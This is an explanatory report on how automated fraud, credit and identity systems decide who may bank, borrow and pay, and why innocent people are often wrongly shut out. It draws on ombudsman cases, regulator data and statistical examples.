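# AI systems that control access to banking, credit and commerce, and due process for people wrongly shut out

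## How automated systems decide who may bank, borrow, pay and sell

Banks, lenders, payment companies and online marketplaces rely on software to decide whom they will serve. It screens payments for fraud, picks out accounts to freeze or close, estimates whether a borrower will repay, and checks that applicants are who they claim to be. A *gatekeeping system* is an automated system whose output decides or strongly shapes whether a person may use one of these services. The *operator* is the company that runs the system and acts on its output. The *affected person* is the person or small business the decision is about, whether or not they are a customer.

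In February 2025, NatWest's systems began flagging payments into a small British company's business account from an overseas client that had been paying it for four years. This happened almost every month, and while the bank's fraud team investigated, the company could not use its debit card or see its account online. Mrs R, a director, said some holds lasted a week and complained of exchange-rate losses. NatWest paid £500 in all for poor service and a suspected exchange-rate loss, but would not explain the flags or promise to end them. Mrs R took the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, and lost. In *DRN-5899318*, a 2025 ruling, the ombudsman found that a bank can stop a legitimate payment without acting unfairly, and did not expect NatWest to reveal its methods even to the ombudsman service. It is therefore unknown whether a hand-written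 rule or a trained model flagged the payments.

In most gatekeeping systems, the operator feeds data about a person or transaction into a model, which returns a *score*, a number indicating how risky the case looks. The operator also sets a *threshold*, the score at which the system switches from allowing to refusing. Choosing the threshold is a business decision, and the operator can change it without changing the model.

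### Screening payments for fraud

A payment check begins when a customer taps a card or presses send. The software collects the amount, the payee, the time, the device and the account's past activity. Some products also track how the customer types or swipes. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software, promote this "behavioural intelligence" in their foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. They also promote datasets that pool transactions from many institutions.

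Hand-written rules, such as one that flags a large first payment to a new payee from a new phone, usually run beside a machine-learning model trained on old payments that the bank later marked as genuine or fraudulent. The payment has to be scored before the money leaves. Mastercard, for example, runs its Consumer Fraud Risk models while a payment awaits authorisation and gives the sending bank a live risk signal, which the bank can use to pause or block the payment (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*).

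Operators often set several thresholds. A payment with a low score goes through, a middling score triggers a warning or a text message asking the customer to confirm, and a high score blocks the payment. A block can also affect the rest of the customer's account. At 3.20am on 1 October 2025, the systems of Kroo, a British online bank, flagged a regular standing order that a Mr H was sending to another account in his own name. Kroo restricted his whole account until 5.07pm, after he had confirmed that the payment was genuine. His other standing orders for the day failed too, and he had to make eleven payments by hand. In *DRN-6048841*, the Financial Ombudsman Service again found for the bank. Kroo's terms allowed it to restrict an account when it had reasonable grounds to suspect misuse, and the ombudsman accepted the flag itself as those grounds.

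Incoming payments can set off the same sequence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6143013*, Barclays' automated system flagged a payment into a small company's account, and the bank blocked both that account and the sender's while it tried to reach the sender. The company got no warning because the automatic process didn't include one, and the ombudsman thought that reasonable for a one-day block. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer who had been buying cryptocurrency for nearly two years when she lost access to her card and online banking over a $1,000 purchase. She answered the bank's text promptly and got her access back after speaking to staff the next morning. Less than a month later, a $2,000 purchase locked her out again.

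In these cases software made the flag, and a person became involved only to decide whether to lift the restriction. This is the usual arrangement in 2025 and 2026. It suits the speed of payments, but human review begins only after the customer has lost access.

### Freezing and closing accounts

Account monitoring is slower. It looks for patterns over weeks or months, mainly to catch money laundering and *money mules*, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. It uses the customer's risk profile (occupation, country, expected turnover), their transactions, and reports from other banks and the public. US rules require banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and to watch for suspicious transactions, as Sanchez-Adams (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Fraud in Focus*, on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

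When a pattern matches a rule or a score crosses the threshold, the system creates an alert. An investigator then closes the alert or investigates further, sometimes by asking the customer for documents. Tide, a British business-banking provider, asked one company director to prove that he was entitled to money in the account. He supplied some evidence, but Tide still closed the account, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5746011*.

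In the United States the investigator may also have to file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR), a confidential report to the government about suspected crime. Sanchez-Adams cites a 2018 banking-industry study in which a sample of the largest US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. An operator that suspects a person of fraud may also record a *fraud marker* against them in a database shared by many firms. Other firms' gatekeeping systems can then use the marker as an input.

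It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a human reviewer decides. Atilio Andrade ran a small remittance business in Valencia. His first bank blocked his accounts without explanation. His second froze his accounts there almost at once, having mislabelled his money transfers as currency exchange, which banks treat as high-risk. The first bank denied using AI to close accounts. After reporters obtained compliance documents describing automated detection of suspicious operations, the bank said that it did use algorithms but that a person always had the final say. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* concludes that nobody can reliably confirm whether an algorithm caused the closure.

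A compliance chief at La Banque Postale told the same investigation that banks employ between 17,000 and 20,000 people in Paris alone to assess alerts. Wells Fargo, however, improperly froze or closed accounts between 2011 and 2016 because it suspected fraud based "largely on an automated fraud detection system", according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2022 the bureau ordered the bank to pay $160 million to more than a million people affected.

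Language models are now used at this stage too. The assistants that Jagtiani and colleagues describe group related alerts into cases, summarise the key transactions and recommend whether to close the alert, ask for more information or escalate. The investigator still signs off, but reads the model's account of the customer first. Many banks and payment apps also direct customers to a chatbot before they can reach staff, so a person who has lost access may first explain the problem to another automated system.

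Some account closures start without an automated model. A New Zealand man sold an identification card for $50, the buyer asked his bank for a refund, and the bank treated the payment as suspected fraud, froze the seller's account and later closed it. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close account over fraud concerns* (2026) upheld the bank's right to do so. To the customer, such a case can look much like an automated one. The Irish Times' *Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (2026) describes two readers who struggled to find out why they had lost access. Customers don't always get their money back when an account is closed. In *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026), Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, says that Bank of America shut his account with about $50,000 inside and that he was still trying to get it back eighteen months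 later.

### Scoring applicants for credit

A lender's question is whether the applicant will repay. Its system combines the application form with a credit report, which lists existing debts, missed payments and recent applications, and sometimes with transactions from the applicant's bank account. Fixed rules come first and can end the matter before any scoring: a recent bankruptcy, say, or a fraud marker. The model then estimates the odds of repayment. Many lenders still use logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant:

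ln(odds of repaying) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact, such as the number of missed payments in the past year, and each b is a weight learned from earlier borrowers. Newer models based on decision trees capture more complicated patterns and produce the same kind of output. Lenders usually convert the odds to a points scale. If 600 points means that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds, then 620 means 60 to 1 and 580 means 15 to 1.

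The cut-off depends on how much the lender gains or loses on each loan. If it earns £30 when a borrower repays and loses £900 on a default, it breaks even when 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, so its cut-off should be 600, the score that corresponds to those odds. A system working correctly will therefore refuse an applicant with 599 points, although about 97 in 100 such people would have repaid. The lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, because it only observes repayment by people it lends to.

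Lenders commonly automate the whole process for credit cards and small personal loans, from application to decision. Some send applications with scores near the cut-off to a human underwriter, and mortgages and larger business loans normally involve one. The score used to approve or refuse an applicant can also set the interest rate or credit limit.

### Verifying identity

Operators check identity when someone opens an account, and often again when a customer changes phones or triggers a fraud alert. Marketplaces also check sellers' identities, though not everywhere, and UK Finance wants a law requiring them to. A remote check normally has three parts, and an applicant has to pass all of them.

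The document check starts with a photograph of a passport or identity card. Software reads the printed details, compares them with the coded lines at the foot of the page, verifies the check digits in those lines, and looks for signs of tampering. For the face match, a neural network converts the document photo and a new selfie into two lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. The liveness test checks whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, a mask or a recording. Some versions require the user to turn their head, while others analyse the image without any prompt.

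Applicants who clearly pass the identity check get through in seconds without human review. If the result is doubtful, they may have to try again, or their case may go to a human reviewer, who often works for the software supplier rather than the bank. Honest applicants can get a doubtful result because of a worn passport, a poor camera or a change in their face.

Generative AI has made identity checks easier to defeat. Fraudsters use deepfakes when opening accounts, invent fake people, and use what BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin call "selfie injections", feeding prepared footage into the check instead of a live camera image. Both firms sell defences against this fraud, so they have an interest in the threat looking large, but the FBI also lists identification documents among the things scammers now make with AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

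### Why operators refuse on suspicion

UK Finance reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, 4% more than the year before, in 4.06 million confirmed cases. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion of unauthorised payments. How much fraud involves AI is much less certain. In its first separate count of AI-related schemes, the FBI attributed $893 million of US losses in 2025 to them, across 22,364 complaints. Total reported losses were $20.9 billion, up 26%, according to the trade site PPC Land, so AI-related schemes made up about 4%. Losses averaged about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, against $21,000 for all complaints. AI's true share of losses is probably higher, since victims who never realise a voice was synthetic won't report it as AI. The FBI has no earlier count to compare, so its figures don't show how fast AI-enabled fraud is growing.

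Speed may matter as much as volume. Jagtiani and colleagues report that traditional wire fraud took two or three days of emails, whereas attacks with deepfakes often finish in under 90 minutes. They conclude that banks should slow down risky transactions to give people time to think. This is sensible, but honest customers will also wait longer when their payments look unusual.

Liability for scam losses adds to this pressure. In an *authorised push payment* scam, criminals trick a customer into sending money willingly. UK losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576 million, according to Computer Weekly. The consumer group Which? notes that the law now requires banks to reimburse most victims. In the first year of the rules, victims got back 88% of the losses the rules covered.

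A small calculation shows what reimbursement does to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the bank's loss if it lets a fraud through, and *c* the bank's cost if it stops an honest payment. Stopping the payment is cheaper for the bank whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × c.

If missing a fraud would cost the bank a £1,000 refund and stopping an honest payment would cost it £10 in staff time and annoyance, the bank does best by stopping every payment for which *p* is above about 1%, including some that are almost 99% likely to be honest. The ombudsman in the Kroo case described the same trade-off and left it to each bank's commercial judgment. The affected person's own losses, such as a missed rent payment or a client who gives up, count towards *c* only if they come back to the bank as compensation (Kroo paid Mr H £40) or lost business.

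Anti-money-laundering law penalizes leniency more heavily, with fines that can run into billions. Bank investigators "choose to err on the safe side", the industry insider Mariola Marzouk told AlgorithmWatch, because they fear being blamed if laundering later comes to light. Yet banks often do more than the law requires. No US law requires a bank to freeze or close an account on suspicion of fraud, Sanchez-Adams argues. The bank may have to file a suspicious activity report and update the customer's risk profile, but beyond that it decides how much risk to accept.

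Investigating alerts is also expensive. Jagtiani and colleagues imagine a regional bank that receives 800 alerts a day, 90% of them false. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 200 hours of staff time a day, most of it spent clearing innocent people. An AI assistant could halve the number of alerts that need manual review and cut each review to 9 minutes, reducing the total to about 60 hours. Without such savings, a long inquiry into a small account can cost more than the bank earns from it, so closing the account is cheaper.

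### Whose interests are at stake

A refusal usually involves more people than the operator and the affected person. A fraud victim, for example, wants a suspect account frozen before the money moves on, which may be the only way to get anything back. British firms have shut hundreds of thousands of suspected mule accounts, while organised criminals continue to move money, according to Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026). But the holder of a suspect account may be innocent. A New Zealand customer received $1,756 from an overseas construction company, which told the bank that someone had obtained the payment under false pretences. The bank froze her accounts and then ended its relationship with her. It was entitled to do so even though she was innocent, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to close customer’s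 accounts despite her innocence in fraudulent transaction* (2026).

Software vendors supply many of the models and much of the pooled data. They can influence thousands of decisions at many operators, but they normally have no contract with the people affected, who may never learn the vendors' names. Regulators set firms' duties to prevent crime and oversee how firms treat their customers. In the NatWest case, the ombudsman could consider compensation for the company that the bank's fraud checks kept locking out, but would not tell NatWest to change the checks. It left their design to the bank, under the oversight of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator.

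## What makes an exclusion wrongful

A *wrongful exclusion* is a refusal, freeze or closure that the true facts, or a defensible rule, would not support. A customer whose bank has frozen an honest account will say that the system made a mistake, and the bank can answer that it worked as intended. Both may be right, because they are judging the decision by different standards. Applying the definition requires separating what was true from what the operator could have known.

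### Three decisions about one person

A gatekeeping system predicts something the operator cannot know at the time of the decision, such as whether an applicant will repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes three decisions about the same person.

The first is the decision that fits the true facts. Let *y* be 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if not, and write 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. The right decision is then

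d* = y.

Here, the "normatively correct" decision is the one that meets the operator's own standard. If a bank aims to lend to people who will repay, it fails by that standard whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid.

The second is the decision that the applicant's true features warrant. Features are the measurable facts that the system takes in, such as income and existing debts. Let *x* stand for the applicant's true features, p(x) for the probability that someone with those features repays, and τ for the threshold. The "epistemically correct" decision is to

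approve if p(x) > τ, and otherwise refuse.

This is the best the lender could do with that information and threshold. Any threshold produces some mistakes, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard deciding how many to accept as an ethical choice.

The third is the decision the lender actually makes. The lender doesn't know p. It has a model, p̂, estimated from earlier borrowers. It may not know x either, only a record, x̃, which could be out of date or describe somebody else. So in practice it will

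approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise refuse.

The lender with the 600-point cut-off, where 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, has a τ of 30/31, or about 97%. Suppose an applicant would repay and her true features are worth 640 points, but her credit file contains a missed payment by another person with the same name. The system scores her at 590 and refuses her. Her true features and the fact that she would repay both supported approval, so the only error was in the record.

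A second applicant scores 590, based on an accurate file and a good model. About 21 people with that score repay for each one who defaults, and he is one of the 21. The lender has applied its threshold correctly and still refused someone who would have repaid. Now suppose his file omits an old debt, so he scores 610. The lender approves the loan and he repays it. The lender has made the right decision about him, but only because the error in his file raised his score above the threshold.

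The same distinctions apply to fraud flags. Suppose a bank stops any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. A customer buying a used car makes a large first payment to a new payee from a new phone, and 3% of payments like that are fraudulent. Those features warrant a stop, even though her payment is honest. If the bank's model mistakenly puts the risk below 1%, her payment goes through by luck. Another customer sends money to a relative he has paid for years, but an app upgrade has wiped the bank's list of his known payees. The true features of his payment warrant letting it through, but the bank blocks it because of the faulty record.

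Since each decision has only two possible values, a refusal that conflicts with the facts has exactly one of two causes. Either the person's true features wrongly indicated refusal, or the system misjudged those features. Better records and better models fix the second problem but not the first, which requires more information about the person or a different threshold.

The affected person usually can't tell which has happened. Mrs R knew that her company's overseas client was genuine and saw that NatWest kept flagging the payments, but only the bank knew which features it had used. Even the operator can't be certain what the true features warrant, because nobody observes p directly and equally good models can make different predictions about the same person (*predictive multiplicity*).

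The second standard also depends on which features the operator chooses to collect. A bank that collects very little information about its customers can make decisions that are epistemically correct but often wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces drafts and handwritten notes. The accusation may have been reasonable based on the submitted text alone, but it is no longer reasonable once the professor has seen the drafts and notes.

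### Why most flagged customers can be innocent

A *false positive* occurs when a system flags an innocent person or an honest transaction as fraudulent or too risky. A system can be right about nearly every honest customer and still produce more false positives than true positives.

A hypothetical bank has ten million accounts, of which 20,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts, or 18,000, and misses the other 2,000. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,980,000 legitimate accounts, or 49,900. About 73% of the 67,900 flagged accounts therefore belong to innocent people.

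In general, let *b* be the base rate (the share of accounts that are fraudulent), *t* the share of fraudulent accounts the system catches, and *f* the share of honest accounts it flags. Then

innocent share of flags = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + tb].

Changing one number at a time shows how much each of them matters.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 49,900 | 73% |
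| The system catches all fraud | 20,000 | 49,900 | 71% |
| It flags 0.1% of honest accounts | 18,000 | 9,980 | 36% |
| 2% of accounts are fraudulent | 180,000 | 49,000 | 21% |

The share of flagged people who are innocent depends mainly on how the false-flag rate compares with the base rate of fraud. Fraud is so rare that even a false-flag rate of half a percent far exceeds it, so most flagged people are innocent. Catching every fraudster would barely change that share. A tenfold rise in the base rate would make most flags correct, even though the system itself would be no better.

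The chance that an honest customer is flagged is easy to confuse with the chance that a flagged customer is honest. At this bank, the first is 1 in 200 and the second is 73%. A software vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that the system leaves 99.5% of honest customers alone, even though most of the customers it flags are honest. The 1 in 200 figure covers only one round of screening. If the bank screened every account monthly and the false flags fell at random, nearly 6% of honest customers would get at least one in a year. In practice, the false flags probably fall repeatedly on a smaller group, because whatever made a customer look odd the first time tends to persist. The New Zealand customer who bought cryptocurrency, for example, lost access to her account twice in about a month.

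A flagged account in this example still has a 26.5% chance of being fraudulent, about 130 times the average. That is an excellent reason to investigate the account, but weak grounds for closing it without a review. The bank may nevertheless save money by closing every flagged account. Under the break-even rule for stopping payments, it does so whenever leaving a fraudster in place costs it more than about 2.8 times as much as losing an honest customer.

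### Mistakes that operators never see

A lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to, so it can count its bad loans but not the people it refused who would have repaid. At a score of 590, that is about 955 of every 1,000 people it refuses.

Researchers use the term *selective labels problem* for cases where an operator's own decisions determine which cases get a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted". *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that set it out, illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data is Missing*, by Garg, Balachandar and Pierson, applies the same point to lending, where the creditor's decision determines which repayment outcomes the model can learn from.

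The missing labels also allow a lender to overestimate a group's risk for years. Suppose people in a new line of work default 2% of the time, and a lender accepts default rates of up to about 3%. By bad luck, three of its first 50 borrowers from that trade default. The model estimates a default rate of 6%, so the lender stops lending to them and gets no new repayment data to correct the estimate. If a risky trade happened to have no early defaults, the lender would underestimate its risk but keep lending, and the losses would tend to correct the estimate soon.

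Lenders can partly get round this. Credit reports sometimes show how a refused applicant handled a loan from another lender, and statisticians can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, using assumptions that the lender's own data can't test. More directly, a lender can approve a random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see whether they repay. With the £30 gain and £900 loss used earlier to set the cut-off, lending to 1,000 applicants at 590 points would cost the lender about £12,000 overall. That is a small amount for a large lender to pay to check its model's predictions about them, but the test would also put some borrowers into default, which would harm them.

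Payment screening gives faster feedback. Kroo learned within a day that Mr H's standing order was genuine because he told the bank. Account closures are more like credit refusals, since a closed account produces no further behaviour to judge. If the bank then records a mistaken closure as confirmed fraud and trains its next model on that record, it builds the mistake into the model. Customers who complain supply some of the missing information, but many who open an account elsewhere will never complain.

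### Sound bets that turn out wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who seems unlikely to repay on all the observable evidence, but who would later win the lottery and repay. Refusing the loan would rest on a wrong prediction, but no check could have revealed the error. They concede that only someone who could foresee everything could successfully contest the refusal.

If that refusal counted as wrongful, every lender would commit thousands of wrongs it could not avoid. In credit, then, "the true facts" should mean the facts at the time of the decision, including relevant facts the lender never asked about. The applicant with 590 points was mistakenly refused, but not wrongfully excluded, if his file was accurate, the model was sound and the cut-off was defensible. Whether a lender can defend a cut-off that turns away people who would very probably repay depends partly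 on whose losses were counted in setting it.

Fraud is different because, by the time a bank closes an account on suspicion, the customer either has or hasn't committed it, and an invoice or a call to the sender may be enough to show which. Closing an innocent person's account is therefore a wrongful exclusion even if the bank acted reasonably on what it knew, just as a court can wrongfully convict an innocent defendant after a fair trial. Kroo's block on Mr H was wrongful in this sense for the hours it lasted, although the ombudsman accepted that the bank had reasonable grounds for it.

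An exclusion can be wrongful even if the operator was not at fault. "Wrongful" describes what happened to the customer, and a blameless error shuts someone out as completely as a careless one. Fault matters more when deciding who should pay.

### Money mules who did not know

Suppose a student takes an online job receiving payments and forwarding them abroad for a small commission, not knowing that the money is stolen. A flag on her account is correct if it means that stolen money passed through the account, but mistaken if it means that she knowingly took part in fraud.

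Each of the bank's possible responses needs its own justification. To hold the money, the bank needs to know only that it was stolen, since the victim's claim to it doesn't depend on what the student believed. Closing the account rests on a prediction that she would let her account be used this way again, which becomes doubtful once someone has explained the scam to her. A fraud marker goes to other firms, which will probably read it as a warning about her honesty. On these facts, the hold is justified and the marker is wrongful, but it is unclear whether the closure is justified.

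The New Zealand customer who received $1,756 from a construction company was in a similar position. Freezing her accounts while the bank traced the payment made sense. The bank was also entitled to end the relationship, but that doesn't mean the facts gave it a reason to.

These cases are difficult in practice because guilty mules also say they didn't know, and others suspected something but took the commission without asking. Whether a mule was deceived, suspicious or complicit, the transactions a monitoring model analyzes follow much the same pattern, with money coming in from a stranger and leaving quickly. The evidence that separates them, such as the recruiter's messages or a report the student made to the police before the bank contacted her, is rarely among the model's features, so somebody has to ask for it.

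### Accurate systems that apply objectionable rules

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside complaints that an operator's principles are themselves bad. Their framework is only for checking decisions against those principles. If a bank decides to refuse people with certain political views and its system identifies them perfectly, all three decisions agree and nothing counts as an error under the framework. The definition of wrongful exclusion includes the words "a defensible rule" to cover this case.

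The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published evidence of such rules on 14 October 2026. It found that between 2020 and September 2025, all nine of the largest banks it supervises, from JPMorgan Chase down to BMO, had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The restricted sectors included coal, firearms, tobacco, detention facilities and digital assets. The review drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents.

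Many of the policies concerned *reputation risk*, the danger that serving a customer will bring the bank bad publicity. The OCC found that the banks mostly had no clear or measurable standard for judging it. Some customers faced extra requirements instead of an outright refusal. The OCC's preliminary findings (2025) had already described policies requiring escalated review, and Comptroller Jonathan Gould argued that "procedural frictions" had the same practical result as a refusal (*OCC Comptroller Gould*, 2026).

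Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, reports cases involving customers on both sides of politics. Capital One turned away organisations supporting abortion rights as well as a gun-rights group. PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private-prison company after President Trump returned to office, though the reputational risks had changed little. A decision based on risk shouldn't change just because the government has changed.

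Employees made most of these decisions. The clearest automated example comes from WePay, a payments company owned by JPMorgan. *Major banks closed accounts of MAGA, pro-life and other conservative groups* (Devine, 2026) reports that WePay's screening system regularly flagged terms such as "MAGA" and "America First" in merchants' profiles, websites and transactions. WePay closed the account of a merchant selling Trump merchandise, saying it promoted hate, violence or racial intolerance. WBAP's *Federal Review Finds JPMorgan Unit Screened For 'MAGA,' Religious Terms* (2026) reports that the system also screened for religious terms.

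What went wrong at WePay depends on which rule it was applying. If the rule was to refuse merchants who promote hatred, it is defensible, but a political slogan is a bad way to detect hatred, so the merchant may have been a false positive. If the rule was to refuse merchants with these politics, the keywords worked well and the problem was the rule itself. A better model would fix the first fault but make the second worse, because it would find more of the people the rule was aimed at. The public findings don't establish which rule WePay was applying.

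The OCC also could not measure how common such refusals were, and not every case showed that politics caused one. For example, TD Bank staff worried about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that had applied for a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it didn't qualify. President Trump, who ordered the OCC's review, is suing JPMorgan for allegedly closing his accounts over politics, which the bank denies. Experts see political motives behind the report, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026). The individual cases are still hard to dismiss because the OCC took them from the banks' own files.

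JPMorgan replied that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it has improved its practices. The Jerusalem Post's *US banks investigated over accusations of political, religious discrimination* reports that a spokesperson told CBS News the bank has since shut down the subsidiary. Several other banks referred questions to the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, which said banks support efforts to prevent such discrimination while managing risk soundly. Mullick (2026) writes in *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices* that banks had earlier blamed regulatory pressure and concerns about financial crime, and that the OCC announced no penalties.

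The complaint about regulators has some merit. OCC examiners assessed banks for reputation risk until March 2025, when the agency told them to stop (OCC, *Bank Supervision*, 2025). Wells Fargo, which declined to lend to two firearms businesses, had noted in an internal review that lenders to the industry could face more supervisory pressure under the Biden administration. This pressure helps explain why a bank would adopt such a rule, but it isn't a better reason to refuse the customer.

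Financial-crime concerns are harder to assess from outside. The OCC accepted that anti-money-laundering duties can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could use them as a pretext. JPMorgan employees altered internal records to remove references to a conservative retailer's political orientation after the bank repeatedly declined to serve it. A reviewer who checked only whether the decision matched the altered file could have missed the objectionable reason.

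## How often people are wrongly refused, and which people

Counting wrongful exclusions directly would require checking a random sample of refusals and closures against the facts. The large public datasets mostly count refusals or complaints, without establishing which refusals were mistakes. Studies of credit reports come closer to a direct count, because participants say whether the data about them is right. Tests of identity checks come closest, because the testers know that the volunteers are who they claim to be.

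### Refusals and closures in the UK

UK banks and building societies report each year how many customer relationships they refused or ended mainly because of financial crime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) released six years of totals in reply to a freedom of information request.

| | 2019/20 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships refused | 385,602 | 1,076,895 | +179% |
| Relationships ended | 256,176 | 473,556 | +85% |
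| Suspicion reports made inside banks | 924,014 | 1,684,712 | +82% |
| Suspicion reports sent to the National Crime Agency | 469,190 | 620,872 | +32% |
| UK staff in financial-crime roles | 11,256 | 20,009 | +78% |

These totals count decisions, not people or mistakes. If four banks refuse the same person, that presumably adds four refusals to the total, and refusing a real money launderer counts the same as refusing an innocent customer.

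The two rows on suspicion reports provide a little more evidence about accuracy. Banks passed on about half of the suspicions raised internally in 2019/20 but only 37% in 2024/25, leaving more than a million that went no further. False alarms may have become more common, or employees may now report weaker suspicions to protect themselves, which would fit what Marzouk told AlgorithmWatch about investigators erring on the safe side. The totals don't show how many of the customers in those million reports still lost their accounts.

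The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives a narrower count, for retail and wholesale banks only. They ended 453,230 relationships in 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 recorded in 2016/17. That rise is probably overstated, because the FCA asked firms only for their best efforts in the first year and warns that those figures may be unreliable. The count has roughly doubled since 2019/20. The FCA doesn't routinely collect the total number of accounts that banks close, whatever the reason.

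The main source for percentages is the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), which gathered data from 34 banks and payment firms for the year to June 2023. It gives the range of rates after excluding the quarter of firms with the lowest rates and the quarter with the highest.

| Type of account | Applications refused | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.1–6.7% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.2–3.4% |
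| Business | 0.2–11.4% | 0.05–1.8% | 1.0–6.9% |
| Basic | 1.0–35.7% | 0.03–1.8% | 0.4–1.8% |

The FCA's ranges compare firms without weighting them by size, so a small payment firm counts as much as a high-street bank. Some firms counted accounts and others counted customers. A few reported suspending or closing more than 70% of their personal accounts. Many closures probably hurt nobody, since dormancy was one of the two most common reasons for action, along with financial crime. Banks rejected a larger share of personal applicants than payment firms did, but payment firms suspended and closed a larger share of their existing accounts. Payment firm customers are therefore more likely to be shut out after their salary has started arriving in the account.

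Small businesses fare worse than individuals on most of these measures. Leading UK banks closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in 2023, or 2.7% of the total, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *UK banks report financial crime & compliance factors significant in SME account closures* (2024). Some banks attributed almost all of their closures to financial crime or regulatory obligations.

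The 2023 data showed a 35.7% refusal rate for basic bank accounts, but the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that most of the variation in refusal rates arose because banks recorded refusals at different stages. A *basic bank account* has no fees and no overdraft. The nine largest providers must offer one to eligible people who can't get another account, and the law lets them refuse on only a few grounds, so a high refusal rate would mean that these accounts were failing as a safety net.

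Suppose 1,000 people who need a basic account approach each of two banks, and each bank turns away 200 of them after financial-crime checks and 8 for other reasons. The first bank runs its checks before the basic-account application begins, so it records 8 refusals out of 800 applications, or 1%. The second runs them afterwards and records 208 out of 1,000, or 20.8%, although both banks turned away the same number of people. A bank at the bottom of the published range may therefore turn away as large a share of people as one at the top.

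The follow-up found problems that a refusal rate would miss. Several banks did little to tell people that basic accounts existed, and some did not make clear that applicants without standard identity documents could use others. The FCA saw no evidence that banks mentioned basic accounts to customers they were dropping over reputation risk, even though banks aren't permitted to refuse a basic account for that reason. An estimated 1.1 million UK adults had no payment account in May 2022, but some didn't want one.

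It is much harder to say which customers lose out. Firms told the FCA in 2023 that refusals, suspensions and closures were most common for UK expatriates among personal customers, and for digital-asset businesses, non-profits and trustees among business customers. But firms can easily search for an overseas address, and they can't report on characteristics they don't record. Many firms could not say how many customers from a given business sector they had turned away, and several changed their stated reasons after rereading the files.

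Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA that banks were more likely to reject applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names, possibly because screening systems flagged certain keywords. The regulator reported the concern and told firms to monitor their automated screening, but published no test of whether the concern was correct. Charities also said that banks had refused people with learning disabilities, assuming they needed someone with power of attorney. These accounts are good reasons to look for a disparity, but nobody has used them to measure one.

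### Closures in the United States

US evidence comes mostly from complaints. The number of people complaining to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about closed checking and savings accounts more than doubled between 2017 and early 2024, according to Sanchez-Adams. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists about 104,200 complaints about checking and savings accounts in 2025, including complaints about scams, overdraft fees and rude staff as well as lost access. It also puts complaints about checking accounts at 69% above the monthly average of the previous two years.

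Complaints can rise even if banks aren't wronging more customers. Complaints to the CFPB spiked in early 2025 after it announced several enforcement cases, and the publicity probably prompted some of them. Checking-account complaints to the OCC in 2025 were about 6% below their average for the previous two years, according to the OCC's *Consumer Complaint Data* (2026). If national banks had suddenly begun treating their customers much worse, complaints to the OCC should have risen too. Those checking-account complaints have since picked up, with 6,717 in the first half of 2026 compared with 11,853 in all of 2025.

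Complaint data also undercount account closures, because a customer who loses several accounts can appear as a single case. In one case that the Senate Banking Committee took from the CFPB's database, a Bank of America customer received seven letters closing ten accounts, including a child's account, a business account and savings. The letters gave no reason, and the phone number on them led to a recording.

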